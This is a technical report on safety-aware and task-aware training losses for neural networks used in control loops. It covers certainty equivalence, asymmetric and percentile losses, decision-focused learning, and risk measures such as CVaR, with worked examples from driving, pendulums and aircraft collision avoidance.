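# Safety-aware and task-aware loss functions for neural networks in control loops

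## How a neural network sits in a control loop and how it is usually trained

In a control loop, a controller measures a physical system, acts on it, and measures again to see the effect. Cruise control, thermostats and autopilots all work this way. Engineers call the controlled system the plant. Many modern loops have a neural network between the sensors and the controller, because nobody can write by hand a formula that turns a camera image into the distance to the car ahead. Designers train the network by minimising a loss function, a number that grows with the network's mistakes on a set of examples. The usual loss functions measure only how far the output is from the true value, while safety-aware and task-aware loss functions also account for how an error affects the plant once the controller acts on the output.

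### The loop in symbols

Corso, Katz and colleagues (2022), in *Risk-Driven Design of Perception Systems*, describe such a loop with a few symbols that fit most cases. The plant is in a true state s. Sensors deliver an observation o, such as an image or a radar return. The network f turns the observation into an estimate, ŝ = f(o), and the controller g turns the estimate into an action, u = g(ŝ). The action moves the plant to a next state s′ with probability T(s′ | s, u), where T stands for the plant's dynamics and whatever part chance plays in them. The new state gives rise to a new observation, and the cycle repeats:

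s → o → ŝ = f(o) → u = g(ŝ) → s′ → o′ → …

The controller has access only to ŝ, not to s, so the error ε = ŝ − s affects the plant only through the action.

Their running example is a pendulum that a controller must keep upright. The state consists of the angle θ from the vertical and the angular velocity ω. The network estimates the state from two consecutive camera frames, since a single frame cannot show speed, and the controller uses the estimate to choose a torque. The safety requirement is that |θ| stay below π/4 (45 degrees) at every time step. The controller meets this requirement when the estimates are perfect. But the images are noisy and coarse and the network is small, so some errors will remain however it is trained, though the designer can influence which ones.

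### Three jobs for the network

A neural network's most common job in a control loop is to estimate the current state, such as the distance to the car ahead. *Typography-Based Monocular Distance Estimation for Advanced Driver-Assistance Systems* (Reddy, 2026) lists this distance as a basic input to collision warning, adaptive cruise control and automatic emergency braking. Production cars get it from radar, laser scanners or pairs of cameras. Estimating it from one ordinary camera would be cheaper, and people use neural networks for this kind of problem.

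A network may instead predict what other agents will do or how an outside quantity will change. For example, a car approaching a crossing needs a prediction of where the pedestrian on the kerb will be in two seconds, and a grid operator needs a forecast of tomorrow's electricity demand. A planner or optimiser often uses the prediction to compare several options.

The remaining job is to model the plant, that is, to approximate T. For example, *Neural Parameter Estimation of RC Thermal Building Models for Model Predictive Control* (Raisch, Germann and colleagues, 2026) treats a building as an electrical circuit in which walls resist the flow of heat and rooms store it. The simplest version has three unknown parameters: the resistance between indoors and outdoors, the heat capacity, and the effective area through which the sun warms the rooms. A network takes records of temperature, sunshine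 and heating power and estimates these parameters. Training compares the circuit's predicted indoor temperature with the measured one. A model predictive controller (MPC) then uses the finished model to plan the heating over a short horizon, applies the first action and plans again.

### The standard losses

Berzal (2025), in *DL101 Neural Network Outputs and Loss Functions*, sets out the losses that nearly everyone starts from. For a numerical output and n examples, the two usual choices are the mean squared error and the mean absolute error:

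MSE = (1/n) Σ (ŝᵢ − sᵢ)²

MAE = (1/n) Σ |ŝᵢ − sᵢ|

For a yes-or-no output, such as whether a pedestrian is present, the network gives a probability p. The cross-entropy loss is −log p if there is a pedestrian and −log(1 − p) if there is none, averaged over the examples. Negative log-likelihood is more general. The network's output defines a probability distribution, and the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability (or density) that this distribution assigns to the actual outcome. Cross-entropy, squared error and absolute error are special cases. Squared error follows from assuming Gaussian noise of constant variance around the prediction, and absolute error from assuming Laplace noise, which has heavier tails. In the ideal case, training on squared error yields the mean of the unknown quantity given the observation, and training on absolute error yields its median. Both are reasonable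 summaries of an uncertain quantity, but neither depends on how the estimate will be used.

When the state has several components, the designer must also put them on a common scale. In *Estimate, Don't Imitate*, Shcherba, Abel and colleagues (2026) train a network to estimate object positions and velocities from camera images for a frozen robot controller (one whose parameters stay fixed). Their state loss divides each component's error by that component's standard deviation in the training data, then squares the result. This makes position errors comparable with velocity errors, but the scale reflects how much each quantity varies in the data, which may have little to do with how strongly the controller reacts to it. They therefore warn that the smallest estimation error may not give the smallest control error.

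One property of the standard losses that matters for control is symmetry, meaning that they penalize an overestimate and an underestimate of the same size equally. If a stationary car is 20 m ahead, estimates of 18 m and 22 m both have a squared error of 4 m². A car that approaches it at 14 m/s (about 50 km/h) and can brake at 5 m/s² needs 19.6 m to stop. In this example, the approaching car starts to brake when the network's estimate of the distance falls to 20 m. If the network always underestimates the distance by 2 m, the car starts to brake at a true distance of 22 m and stops with 2.4 m to spare. If the network always overestimates it by 2 m, the car starts to brake at 18 m and hits the stationary car at 4 m/s.

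Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Perception Simplex*, make the same distinction for obstacle detection in general. An obstacle that seems too near reduces performance but does not endanger collision avoidance, while one that seems too far away undermines every safety decision based on the distance. Braking early still causes problems, especially for the driver behind. Ganiuly, Bolatbek and Smaiyl (2025), in *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks*, fed biased distances to two simple rule-based controllers in simulation. Overestimating the distance by 20 percent delayed braking on the highway by half a second on average. Underestimating it raised the frequency of emergency braking by 46.2 percent in stop-and-go traffic and cut the average speed by 8.1 percent. The figures would differ for other controllers, but the two directions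 of error clearly have different kinds of consequences.

Cross-entropy also ignores which errors are more dangerous. It assigns the same loss, 2.3, to a probability of 0.1 for a pedestrian who is there and a probability of 0.9 for a pedestrian who is not. An asymmetric loss, which penalizes one sign of error more than the other, does not always solve the problem. When the pendulum in Corso and colleagues' example leans 0.2 radians to one side, an error of −0.2 makes it look upright, so the controller applies no torque when it should. An error of +0.2 still produces a torque in the right direction. When the pendulum leans the other way, the positive error becomes the dangerous one.

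The other property is that the loss averages over all examples with equal weight, so a rare situation has little weight however dangerous it is. In a set of 10,000 driving frames, for example, ten might come from moments just before an emergency stop. An error of 4 m on each of those ten frames adds only 0.016 m² to the mean squared error. Reducing the error on all the other frames from 0.50 m to 0.48 m would more than offset that.

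Averaging over the components of the state can mislead in a similar way. *Not All Errors Matter* (2026) describes a controlled experiment that added noise either to the parts of the state that a planner needed or to parts that it did not. Planning succeeded in 97 percent of episodes with a model whose total error was 0.080, all of it in the irrelevant parts. It succeeded in 85 percent with a model that had a lower total error, 0.059, but had errors in the relevant parts. Because the experimenters placed the noise by hand, the result shows that a model with lower total error can lead to worse planning, but not how often this happens in practice. Raisch and colleagues cite a test in a real building where a neural network gave the best temperature predictions, but a linear model that needed daily refitting gave the best control.

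### Open-loop tests and closed loops

An open-loop test runs the network on recorded data and compares its outputs with the record. Nothing that the network puts out changes the next frame. In a closed loop the network, the controller and the plant run together, in simulation or in reality, and each output affects the next input. (Control engineers also speak of open-loop control, meaning a controller that ignores the plant's response, such as a boiler on a timer. That is a different matter.)

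In a recording, o′ is fixed, but in a closed loop it depends on s′, which depends on u = g(ŝ) and therefore on the error in ŝ. If a network overestimates the distance to a car by 2 m, the car will soon be closer than a careful driver would allow, and the training data may contain few images like the ones the network then receives. The likelihood argument behind the standard losses assumes that examples are independent and come from one fixed distribution. A closed loop violates both assumptions, and the inputs can drift away from anything in the training set.

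The most direct comparison of open-loop and closed-loop tests comes from driving research. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) collects published results for seven driving planners, networks that output a path for the car. The planner with the smallest deviation from the recorded paths (0.73) had the second-lowest closed-loop driving score, 37.72 out of 100. The planner with the highest score, 65.89, had a deviation of 0.92. Smaller deviations tended to go with better driving (rank correlation −0.36), but seven planners are too few to distinguish this from chance (p = 0.43). In an earlier study of 45 driving models, described in *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (2020), even the best offline measures predicted closed-loop driving only loosely.

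*Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) traces disagreements between open-loop and closed-loop results to four causes. First, an open-loop test puts the system in states that an expert reached, while a closed-loop test puts it in states that its own actions led to. Second, the recorded path is often only one of several good ones, and the open-loop score penalizes the others. Third, other road users in a recording cannot react to the system. Fourth, closed-loop results depend on the controller and the simulator, so they also warrant some care.

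Small errors can also accumulate. Wang and colleagues describe a planner that drives slightly too slowly. In a four-second open-loop test, it loses about 2 percent of its progress score. Over a whole route, it may miss a green light, fall behind schedule while it waits, and run out of time, scoring near zero. They propose this as a plausible mechanism but did not test it.

### Task cost, task-aware loss and safety-aware loss

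The task cost is the number that says how badly the closed loop did. It usually adds up a cost c for each state and action along a run and takes the expected value over many runs:

J(f) = E[ Σₜ c(sₜ, uₜ) ]

For the pendulum, c is the deviation from the vertical. For a heated building, it might combine energy use and discomfort. In the comparison of seven planners, the driving score is the share of the route that the car completed, multiplied by a penalty factor for each offence: 0.50 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.60 for hitting a vehicle, 0.70 for running a red light and 0.70 for driving too slowly. The task cost is the shortfall from the maximum score. Whoever designed the score chose to penalise driving too slowly as heavily as running a red light, and any loss derived from a task cost reflects such choices.

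A task-aware loss is a training loss that depends on how the network's error affects the task cost. A safety-aware loss is a task-aware loss in which the cost is harm or the violation of a safety constraint. A loss that trains a building model to save energy is task-aware but not safety-aware. In a simple safety-aware loss, Corso and colleagues add a term λρ(s, ŝ − s) to the standard loss, where ρ measures the risk of making the error ŝ − s in state s and λ sets the weight of that risk.

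A paper's title is not a reliable guide to whether its loss is safety-aware. *Safety-oriented pedestrian trajectory prediction at urban intersections using time-to-collision and crossing-zone context* (2026) rightly observes that prediction errors differ in their consequences, and its loss multiplies the squared error by a penalty factor whenever the error in a coordinate exceeds a threshold. But the added penalty depends only on the size of the error, so this is a standard loss that rises more steeply for large errors. It penalizes a large error about a pedestrian walking away from the road as much as an equally large error about one stepping into it. *STRAP* (2025), which predicts other vehicles' paths, comes closer to the definition. It scales squared error and negative log-likelihood by an estimate of the risk in the scene, so the same error is penalized more in a dangerous situation.

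### The design task

The designer has a plant, a controller, a task cost and some data, and must choose a training loss so that the network that minimises it also gives a low J(f). Minimising J(f) directly is rarely practical because it requires running the loop repeatedly during training, and the events that matter most hardly ever occur.

For linear systems, the difference between a standard training loss and the closed-loop cost can be written exactly. *Generalizable Output Feedback Optimal Control via Transformers Without Explicit State Estimation* (2026) trains a network to imitate an optimal controller. The network's excess cost equals a weighted average of its squared deviation from the action the optimal controller would have taken given the same data. The weights come from the control problem, and the average is taken over the network's own closed-loop runs. The training loss measures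 the same deviation, but with different weights and on the optimal controller's runs, so a low training loss does not bound the closed-loop cost. Correcting the discrepancy involves changing both the weights in the loss and the states used for training.

In order, the work runs as follows. Steps 4 to 6 are alternatives, one for each of the network's three jobs.

1. Decide whether standard training is enough, as it can be when acting on an estimate as if it were true (certainty equivalence) loses little.
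2. Turn the safety requirement into a risk score for each error in each state.
3. Weight the errors in the loss by how dangerous they are.
4. For a state estimator, train through the fixed controller, so that the loss registers what an error does to the action.
5. For a predictor that feeds an optimiser, train on the cost of the optimiser's decisions, an approach with the name decision-focused learning.
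6. For a plant model, fit the model to the needs of the controller that will plan with it.
7. Train on the states that the loop itself visits.
8. Add terms for stability or constraints where the application calls for a guarantee, and establish what the guarantee covers.
9. Run the closed loop with the new network and with a conventionally trained one, and compare the harm.

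## Deciding whether standard training is enough

A task-aware loss takes more work than a standard one because the designer must specify a task cost and often needs a simulator. The resulting network may also suit only one controller. It therefore makes sense to check first whether a different loss could lower the task cost at all. For linear plants with quadratic costs, theory shows fairly clearly that it usually can't. Real loops depart from that case in several ways, any of which might make a task-aware loss useful.

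### The linear-quadratic-Gaussian case

In the linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) problem, a plant in state s that receives action u moves to the state s′ = As + Bu + w, where A and B are fixed matrices and w is Gaussian noise. The sensors measure a linear function of the state, with separate Gaussian noise added. The cost of each step is quadratic in the state and the action, for example the squared distance from a target plus the squared control effort. If the controller could measure the state exactly, the best action would be u = Ks. The Riccati recursion computes the matrix K from A, B and the cost, working backwards from the last time step.

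In practice the controller has only an estimate ŝ of the state. The simplest approach is to treat ŝ as exact and use the same K, so that u = Kŝ. This is called certainty equivalence, and it is optimal in the LQG problem when ŝ is the conditional mean, the average of all states that fit the observations and actions so far, weighted by their probability. The designer can therefore build the estimator without considering the controller.

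Maynard-Zhang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Performance Gaps Between Open-Loop, Certainty-Equivalent, and Optimal Control Under Action-Dependent Observations*, derive an identity that gives the price of an estimation error. However the controller chooses its actions, the expected cost of a run is

J = C + Σₜ E[ (uₜ − Kₜsₜ)ᵀ Nₜ (uₜ − Kₜsₜ) ]

Here C is the cost of a run with perfect knowledge of the state, and Kₜsₜ is the optimal action given that knowledge. The matrix Nₜ combines the penalty on control effort with the effect of the action on later costs. The sum is the excess cost due to imperfect knowledge of the state. With u = Kŝ, each term becomes E[(ŝ − s)ᵀKᵀNK(ŝ − s)], a squared estimation error weighted by how strongly the controller reacts to it. The derivation uses the linear dynamics and the quadratic cost but not the sensor model, so the identity also holds when a camera and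 a neural network supply the estimate.

In a one-dimensional problem, the standard loss can equal the excess task cost. Take the plant s′ = s + u + w with a cost of s² + u² per step. Over a long run, K settles at −0.618 and N at 2.618, so K²N equals 1 and the excess cost per step is exactly the mean squared error of the estimate.

### Why reweighting gains nothing in the ideal case

When the state has several components, KᵀNK usually gives them unequal weights, and it seems natural to put the same weights into the training loss. In the ideal case this makes no difference. Fix an observation o, let m be the conditional mean of the state given o, and let Σ be the covariance of the state around m. For any fixed weight matrix W that never rewards an error,

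E[ (ŝ − s)ᵀW(ŝ − s) | o ] = (ŝ − m)ᵀW(ŝ − m) + tr(WΣ)

The cross terms vanish because s − m averages to zero. The last term, the trace of WΣ (the sum of its diagonal entries), does not depend on the estimate. The first term is never negative and is zero at ŝ = m. So the conditional mean m is the best estimate whatever W is, even if an error in speed is penalised a hundred times as much as an equal error in distance. A network that minimises plain squared error already outputs m if it can represent m and has enough data. The argument applies to each observation separately, so it also holds when the weights vary with the observation.

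The term tr(WΣ) is the loss due to uncertainty that the sensors leave unresolved. A better camera or a longer sequence of frames can reduce it, but a new loss function on the same inputs cannot.

### What breaks the argument

Often the first assumption to fail is that the network has enough capacity. A network small enough for an onboard computer may be unable to represent m, so it can reduce one error only by increasing another. For example, it might be able to reach squared errors of either 0.10 in distance and 0.30 in speed, or 0.40 in distance and 0.10 in speed. The first option has the lower total squared error, 0.40 against 0.50. But if squared error in speed harms control five times as much as squared error in distance, the weighted totals are 1.60 and 0.90, and the second option is clearly better. Scarce data have a similar effect, because the trained network then has some error in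 every component of m, and errors in some components harm control more than errors in others.

Weights that depend on the true state change the best estimate. If the weight is w(s), the best estimate of a single quantity is E[w(s)s | o] / E[w(s) | o], a mean shifted towards the states with high weights. For example, if a blurred image fits a car at 15 m and a car at 25 m equally well, the ordinary mean is 20 m. If errors about the nearer car count three times as much, the best estimate is (3 × 15 + 25)/4 = 17.5 m. A network trained on plain squared error would not learn to output 17.5 m, however much data or capacity it had. Such weights arise whenever the plant or the cost is nonlinear enough that the same error does more harm in some states than in others.

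Asymmetric penalties also change which estimate is best. Suppose that, given the image, the distance to the car ahead has a normal distribution with mean 20 m and standard deviation 2 m, and that the penalty per metre is 9 units for an overestimate and 1 unit for an underestimate. Raising the estimate slightly adds 9 units per metre if the true distance is below it and saves 1 unit per metre if the true distance is above it. These effects balance on average when the true distance has a 10 percent chance of being below the estimate, so the best estimate is the 10th percentile, 20 − 1.28 × 2 ≈ 17.4 m. Its expected penalty is 3.5 units, compared with 8.0 for the mean, 20 m.

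The pinball loss trains a network to output such a percentile directly. For a chosen fraction τ it is

ℓ(s, ŝ) = τ(s − ŝ) if s ≥ ŝ, and (1 − τ)(ŝ − s) if s < ŝ

With τ = 0.1, the loss penalizes overestimates nine times as heavily as underestimates of the same size. At τ = 0.5, it is half the absolute error. Operations researchers use the same loss in the newsvendor problem, where a shop must order stock before it knows the demand and loses one amount of money for each unsold item and another for each missed sale.

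Hard constraints can be seen as an extreme form of asymmetry. The quadratic cost in the LQG problem has no sudden jumps, so running one centimetre past a limit barely increases it. Under the distribution above, a car that plans to use all of an estimated 20 m to stop hits the obstacle in half of all cases. To reduce that to 1 percent, the car must plan with the 1st percentile, about 15.3 m. The designer can train for this percentile by setting τ = 0.01, although few training examples will fall that far into the tail.

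A standard loss can also produce the values 17.4 m and 15.3 m. The network learns the mean and standard deviation by minimizing negative log-likelihood, and the controller then subtracts 1.28 or 2.33 standard deviations from the mean. This works well if the distribution is normal.

### Fitting the data first, or fitting to the decision

Suppose now that the distribution is not normal. Given the camera image, the nearest vehicle is either a car at 22 m, with 80 percent probability, or a motorcycle at 12 m, with 20 percent probability. The mean is again 20 m, and the standard deviation is 4 m. A network that fits a normal distribution by likelihood will therefore put the 10th percentile at 14.9 m. With the nine-to-one costs, the expected cost of that estimate is 10.9, while the best estimate, 12 m, has an expected cost of 8.0. More data would not help, because the model is misspecified, meaning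 that no normal distribution matches the true one. Training the same model on the pinball cost of its 10th percentile would produce the best estimate, since some combination of mean and standard deviation puts that percentile at 12 m, although the fitted distribution would still be wrong.

Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues (2023), in *Estimate-Then-Optimize versus Integrated-Estimation-Optimization versus Sample Average Approximation*, prove a general version of this. They compare three ways to get from data to a decision by their regret, the extra cost compared with the best decision. The first fits a model by maximum likelihood and then chooses the best decision under that model. The second, integrated training, picks the model parameters whose decisions have the lowest average cost on the data. The third uses no model and picks the decision with the lowest average cost on the data. Integrated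 training has lower regret than fitting first when the model is misspecified. The order reverses when the model class contains the truth and data are ample. In that case, the regret from fitting first is no more likely than the regret from integrated training to exceed any given threshold.

The reason is that maximum likelihood extracts as much information about the parameters as a large sample allows, while a decision cost may ignore much of the information in each example. In the normal example with unknown mean and standard deviation, maximum likelihood uses the value of every recorded distance to estimate the 10th percentile, whereas minimizing the pinball loss gives the 10th percentile of the sample. The sample percentile has about 1.6 times the sampling variance of the likelihood-based estimate, so pinball training needs about 60 percent more examples for the same precision.

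Real models are never exactly right, so a designer needs to know how wrong a model must be before integrated training becomes the better choice. In *Dissecting the Impact of Model Misspecification in Data-Driven Optimization*, Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues (2025) measure misspecification by the difference in cost between the decisions the two methods would reach with unlimited data. In the motorcycle example, this is 10.9 − 8.0 = 2.9. They find that integrated training has fewer large regrets when the difference is substantial, and that fitting first has fewer when the model is nearly right. When the model is misspecified, integrated training also typically approaches its limit faster, at a rate of 1/n compared with 1/√n for fitting first, where n is the number of examples.

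The most detailed picture comes from Lan, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *The Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Data-Driven Optimization*. They compare the amount of misspecification with the sampling noise, which shrinks as 1/√n. The regrets then rank as follows:

| Misspecification compared with sampling noise | Lowest regret | Middle | Highest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Much smaller | Fit first | Integrated | No model |
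| About equal | Depends on the problem | Depends on the problem | Depends on the problem |
| Much larger | No model | Integrated | Fit first |

In the middle case, fitting first has the lowest variance and the highest bias, and integrated training lies between the other two methods on both. More data reduces the noise but not the misspecification. Very roughly, misspecification starts to dominate at 1 percent with 10,000 examples and at 0.1 percent with a million, so the case for a task-aware loss often becomes stronger as data accumulate. However, Lan and colleagues show that misspecification hardly affects the decision if a small change in the model's own parameters would imitate it.

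These theorems cover single decisions, independent examples and smooth costs, so they offer guidance for a closed loop but no guarantee. Even a network with millions of parameters is misspecified if its output layer can express only normal distributions and the true distribution has two peaks.

### How much certainty equivalence can cost

Certainty equivalence is generally not optimal outside the LQG case, but several bounds limit how far its performance can fall below the optimum. When the bound is small, a task-aware loss can improve performance only slightly.

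The most encouraging results concern plant models. Here certainty equivalence means fitting A and B to data and computing K as if the fitted matrices were exact. Mania, Tu and Recht (2019), in *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, show that if the errors in both matrices are at most ε, the excess cost is at most a constant times ε². Model error typically falls as 1/√N with N samples, so this bound falls as 1/N. The earlier bound for a robust controller, which explicitly allows for model error, shrinks only in proportion to ε.

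The result holds only when ε is small enough, and the threshold is stricter than for the robust controller. If the model error exceeds that threshold, the certainty-equivalent controller is not guaranteed to keep the plant stable. The bound is also too loose to give a usable number. Its constant contains the fifteenth power of a quantity that measures the size of the plant and controller matrices, and if that quantity is 3, the factor is already 14 million. A designer can still use the theorem as a qualitative guide, since it shows that the controller loses very little performance when the model is accurate but may fail to stabilize the plant when the model is poor.

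A designer rarely knows the error in A and B but can measure prediction error. In *Towards a Dimension-Free Understanding of Adaptive Linear Control*, Perdomo, Agarwal and colleagues (2021) prove a bound in which the error in A counts only in the directions the state takes while a stabilising controller runs, so directions the plant hardly visits need little accuracy. The error measured this way is essentially the ordinary prediction error, and the excess control cost scales with roughly its square. The bound requires the fitted model to start within a fixed distance of the true one.

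Smooth nonlinear plants can behave similarly. *Logarithmic Regret for Nonlinear Control* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) studies plants whose dynamics have a known form but some unknown parameters. An algorithm estimates the parameters by least squares, designs a controller as if the estimates were exact, and repeats this over many episodes. Its total excess cost grows only as a power of the logarithm of the number of episodes, provided that data from the optimal controller would be enough to identify the parameters. Because the true dynamics are assumed to have the known form, this result also belongs to the well-specified case.

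For networks that estimate the state from images, the known guarantees are weaker. Dean and Recht (2020), in *Certainty Equivalent Perception-Based Control*, study a linear plant with a camera-like sensor and a cost equal to the largest deviation from a reference path or the largest control effort. Let ε be the worst estimation error anywhere in a region of states. As long as the plant stays in that region,

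excess cost ≤ ε × (sensitivity of the closed loop to measurement error)

A counterexample shows why the average error cannot replace the worst-case error. In it, an unstable plant relies on a network that is exact everywhere in an interval except at one point, where it outputs zero. The network's mean squared error over the interval is zero because a single point has zero probability. Yet a reference path through that point takes the state to the edge of the interval. Beyond the edge, the network again outputs zero, and the state grows without limit. The example is artificial, since real networks rarely fail at a single point, but a small cluster of bad images along a common route could have the same effect.

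The region must also leave room for measurement errors to displace the vehicle. If the reference paths reach 10 m from the centre, ε is 0.5 m and each metre of measurement error can displace the vehicle by up to 3 m, the network must be accurate out to 11.5 m. This accuracy needs a lot of data. Dean and Recht prove an error bound for kernel regression, which averages the labels of similar training images. The bound shrinks as the number of samples raised to the power −1/(p + 4), where p is the number of state variables that affect the image. Ignoring logarithmic factors, halving the bound takes 64 times as many samples for p = 2 and 1,024 times as many for p = 6. A less sensitive controller also lowers the bound, and it may take less work than collecting more data or designing a new loss.

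*Sub-optimality bounds for certainty equivalent policies in partially observed systems* (Bozkurt, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) covers nonlinear plants and any estimator, including one trained on an unusual loss. Its bound depends on η, the expected estimation error given everything observed so far, maximized over all possible histories. If the plant and costs are smooth, certainty equivalence loses at most 2ηL compared with the best possible controller, where L collects the smoothness constants over the remaining run. When sensor noise never exceeds r, the bound is 2rL. If the error is usually below 0.5 m but can reach 10 m with a probability of up to 2 percent, η is at most 0.98 × 0.5 + 0.02 × 10 = 0.69 m. The 2 percent limit must hold after every history, so a fog bank that blocks the camera's view for a minute violates it, because after the first few seconds another bad image is almost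 certain.

This bound is less useful for safety for two reasons. First, a cost that jumps at the moment of collision is not smooth, so the bound no longer shrinks to zero with the error. Second, L can grow quickly with the length of the run. If a gap between two states widens by 10 percent per step under the same action, then after 50 steps the smoothness constant of the future cost can be more than 1,100 times that of a single step. An upright pendulum has this property even when a good controller holds it steady. A large bound therefore doesn't show that certainty equivalence performs badly.

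Certainty equivalence is the wrong approach when the controller's actions affect how much it learns about the state. Bozkurt and colleagues describe a controller that can accept a penalty to take a sensing action that reveals the true state. Slowing down before a blind corner to get a better view is an everyday example. A certainty-equivalent controller never takes this action, because it treats its estimate as exact and sees no value in further information. Maynard-Zhang and colleagues analyse a one-dimensional plant whose sensor signal is proportional to the action. When the estimate is near zero, the certainty-equivalent action is also near zero, and the next observation is almost pure noise. If the sensor is very weak, no controller gains more than a fixed amount over a plan made in advance. For a range of stronger sensors, occasional deliberate probing yields a gain that grows in proportion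 to the length of the run, while certainty equivalence still gains only a fixed amount. A better loss for the estimator would not close this gap, because the controller would still choose its actions without considering what they reveal.

### A checklist

A designer with a simulator, a working controller and a conventionally trained network can settle most of these questions by experiment.

1. Give the controller the true state, or the true future if the network is a predictor. If the controller is well designed, the fall in task cost is about the most that any new loss could achieve. If the loop still performs badly, work on the controller first.
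2. Train a larger network, or the same one on more data, with the standard loss. A task cost that keeps falling suggests that capacity or data is the bottleneck. Where neither can grow, weight the errors by their effect on the plant.
3. Add a constant offset to the estimates, say 1 m in each direction, and rerun the loop. If one direction lowers the task cost, the costs are probably asymmetric, and a percentile will serve better than the mean.
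4. For each hard limit, decide what probability of violation is acceptable. Then train for the matching percentile, or have the controller keep a margin of the same size.
5. Compare the predicted distributions with fresh data. About 10 percent of the true distances should lie below the predicted 10th percentile. A clear departure points to a misspecified model and favours training on the cost of the decision, especially with a large data set.
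6. Look for the largest errors in the region where the plant operates, whatever the average is. Isolated large errors call for more data in those places or a less sensitive controller.
7. Ask whether the actions affect what the sensors can deliver. If they do, the controller must take the value of information into account, and no loss for the estimator will do this in its place.

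## Turning a safety requirement into a risk score for each error

Once the checks point to a task-aware loss, the designer needs a number for the harm that each error would do. The safety requirement does not give this number directly, because "no near collision" applies to a whole flight, whereas the network makes a new error on every camera frame, and most of these errors have no effect. The designer therefore has to score finished runs, combine the scores of all the ways a run might continue, and then work out how much risk a single error adds.

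### Scoring a run

Corso and colleagues count a near mid-air collision when two aircraft come within 50 m vertically and 100 m horizontally at the same time. The simplest cost is 1 for a run with such an event and 0 for any other run. It matches the requirement exactly, but aircraft that pass 51 m apart vertically get the same score as aircraft that pass 500 m apart. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) makes the same criticism of self-driving research, where many training rewards contain only a penalty for collisions. *WorldRFT* (2025) still uses this design to fine-tune a driving planner, with a penalty when the car's outline overlaps another road user's and a reward of zero otherwise.

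A graded cost also measures how close the run came to a violation. Stanford AI Lab's *black box safety validation* describes two common measures. One is the miss distance, such as the closest approach of two aircraft. The other is robustness, which applies to requirements written in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about events over time. For the pendulum with a 45-degree limit, robustness is the smallest margin to the limit during the run. A run that peaks at 40 degrees has a robustness of 5 degrees, and one that peaks at 50 degrees has a robustness of −5 degrees.

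Graded penalties help training because they give a signal before anything goes wrong. In *A Risk-Field Enhanced Closed-Loop Digital Twin Framework for Autonomous Driving Safety Validation* (2026), a simulated driver that learned from a continuous risk score improved more steadily than drivers whose main penalty came only after they crashed or left the road.

However, the score no longer matches the requirement. Corso and colleagues score an aircraft encounter as 150 − |h|, where h is the altitude difference in metres when the aircraft pass, and scores run from 0 to 150. A miss by 49 m scores 101 and a miss by 51 m scores 99, although only the first is within the 50 m limit for a near collision. Widening a miss from 45 m to 55 m lowers the score by 10, and so does widening one from 100 m to 110 m. A designer who cares about the limit can add a fixed penalty for crossing it.

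### Expected cost, worst case and CVaR

The same error can end well or badly, depending on the wind, the other aircraft and the network's outputs on later images. Each error therefore has a distribution of future costs, which the designer must reduce to one number. *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?* (Majumdar and Pavone, 2017) compares the usual ways of doing so. The expected cost treats a rare disaster as equivalent to a frequent nuisance if the two have the same average. Requiring a car to be safe even in the worst case would rule out driving, because a crash is always possible.

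Conditional value at risk (CVaR) lies between them. It is the average cost of the worst outcomes, where the designer chooses what fraction of all outcomes to include. *Adversarially Robust Control of Conditional Value-at-Risk via Rockafellar-Uryasev Conformal Inference* (2026) traces the measure to work by Rockafellar and Uryasev in 2000. Suppose a designer simulates 100 encounters with each of two aircraft detectors and applies the cost above. With detector A, 90 encounters cost 20 and ten cost 30, so the aircraft always pass at least 120 m apart. With detector B, 98 encounters cost 10 and the other two, which are direct hits, cost 150.

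| Measure | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | 21 | 12.8 |
| 95th percentile | 30 | 10 |
| CVaR, worst 10 percent | 30 | 38 |
| CVaR, worst 5 percent | 30 | 66 |
| Worst case | 30 | 150 |

For detector B, the worst 10 percent consists of the two direct hits and eight encounters at 10, which average 38. B still has the lower expected cost and the lower 95th percentile. The 95th percentile doesn't depend on how much the collisions cost, because they make up only 2 percent of the encounters. Majumdar and Pavone give a more extreme example, in which two options differ mainly in their worst 20 percent of outcomes, where one costs 3 and the other ten billion. The second option has the lower 70th percentile because its middle outcome costs 1.99 instead of 2. A limit on the probability of exceeding some cost has the same weakness, though it works well for yes-or-no events such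 as collisions.

Another popular choice is to add the variance to the mean, but this can lead a robot to choose an option that is never better and sometimes worse. In their example, one controller costs 1, 2, 3 or 4 under four equally likely disturbances, and another costs 2, 2, 3 or 4 under the same four. The mean plus variance is 3.75 for the first and 3.44 for the second, so a robot that minimised this sum would choose the second. CVaR, the expected cost and the worst case all avoid this mistake.

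Papers use opposite conventions for α in CVaR. For the worst 10 percent, Corso and colleagues write α = 0.9, while Majumdar and Pavone write α = 0.1. From here on, this report uses the first convention, in which α = 0 gives the expected cost and CVaR approaches the worst case as α approaches 1. A common shortcut formula for CVaR averages all costs at or above the chosen percentile, but it fails when many costs equal that percentile. Detector B's 90th percentile is 10, and all 100 encounters cost at least 10, so the shortcut would average all of them and return 12.8 instead of 38.

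CVaR also needs a lot of data because it depends on the rarest events. For example, the worst 1 percent of 1,000 simulated runs is only ten runs.

### Charging for needless caution

If a loss function penalizes only harm, a useless system can minimize it. *ACAS X* (Rosenkrans, 2014) reports on a collision avoidance system for airliners, from the family on which the controller in Corso and colleagues' aircraft experiment is loosely based. In it, Michael Castle, an engineer working for the US Federal Aviation Administration, explains that a system that alerted pilots all the time would in theory be perfectly safe. The designers therefore penalize alerts too. In Castle's example, a near collision has a weight of −1 and an alert −0.01, so an alert improves the expected score only if it lowers the probability of a near collision by more than one percentage point.

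The older system, TCAS, shows why alerts need a penalty. Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos (2012), in *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, found that in some situations more than 80 percent of TCAS alerts came during normal procedures with no collision risk. In their simulations, the new system cut collision risk by 47 percent and alerts by 40 percent compared with TCAS, but it issued 38 percent more alerts on approaches to closely spaced parallel runways.

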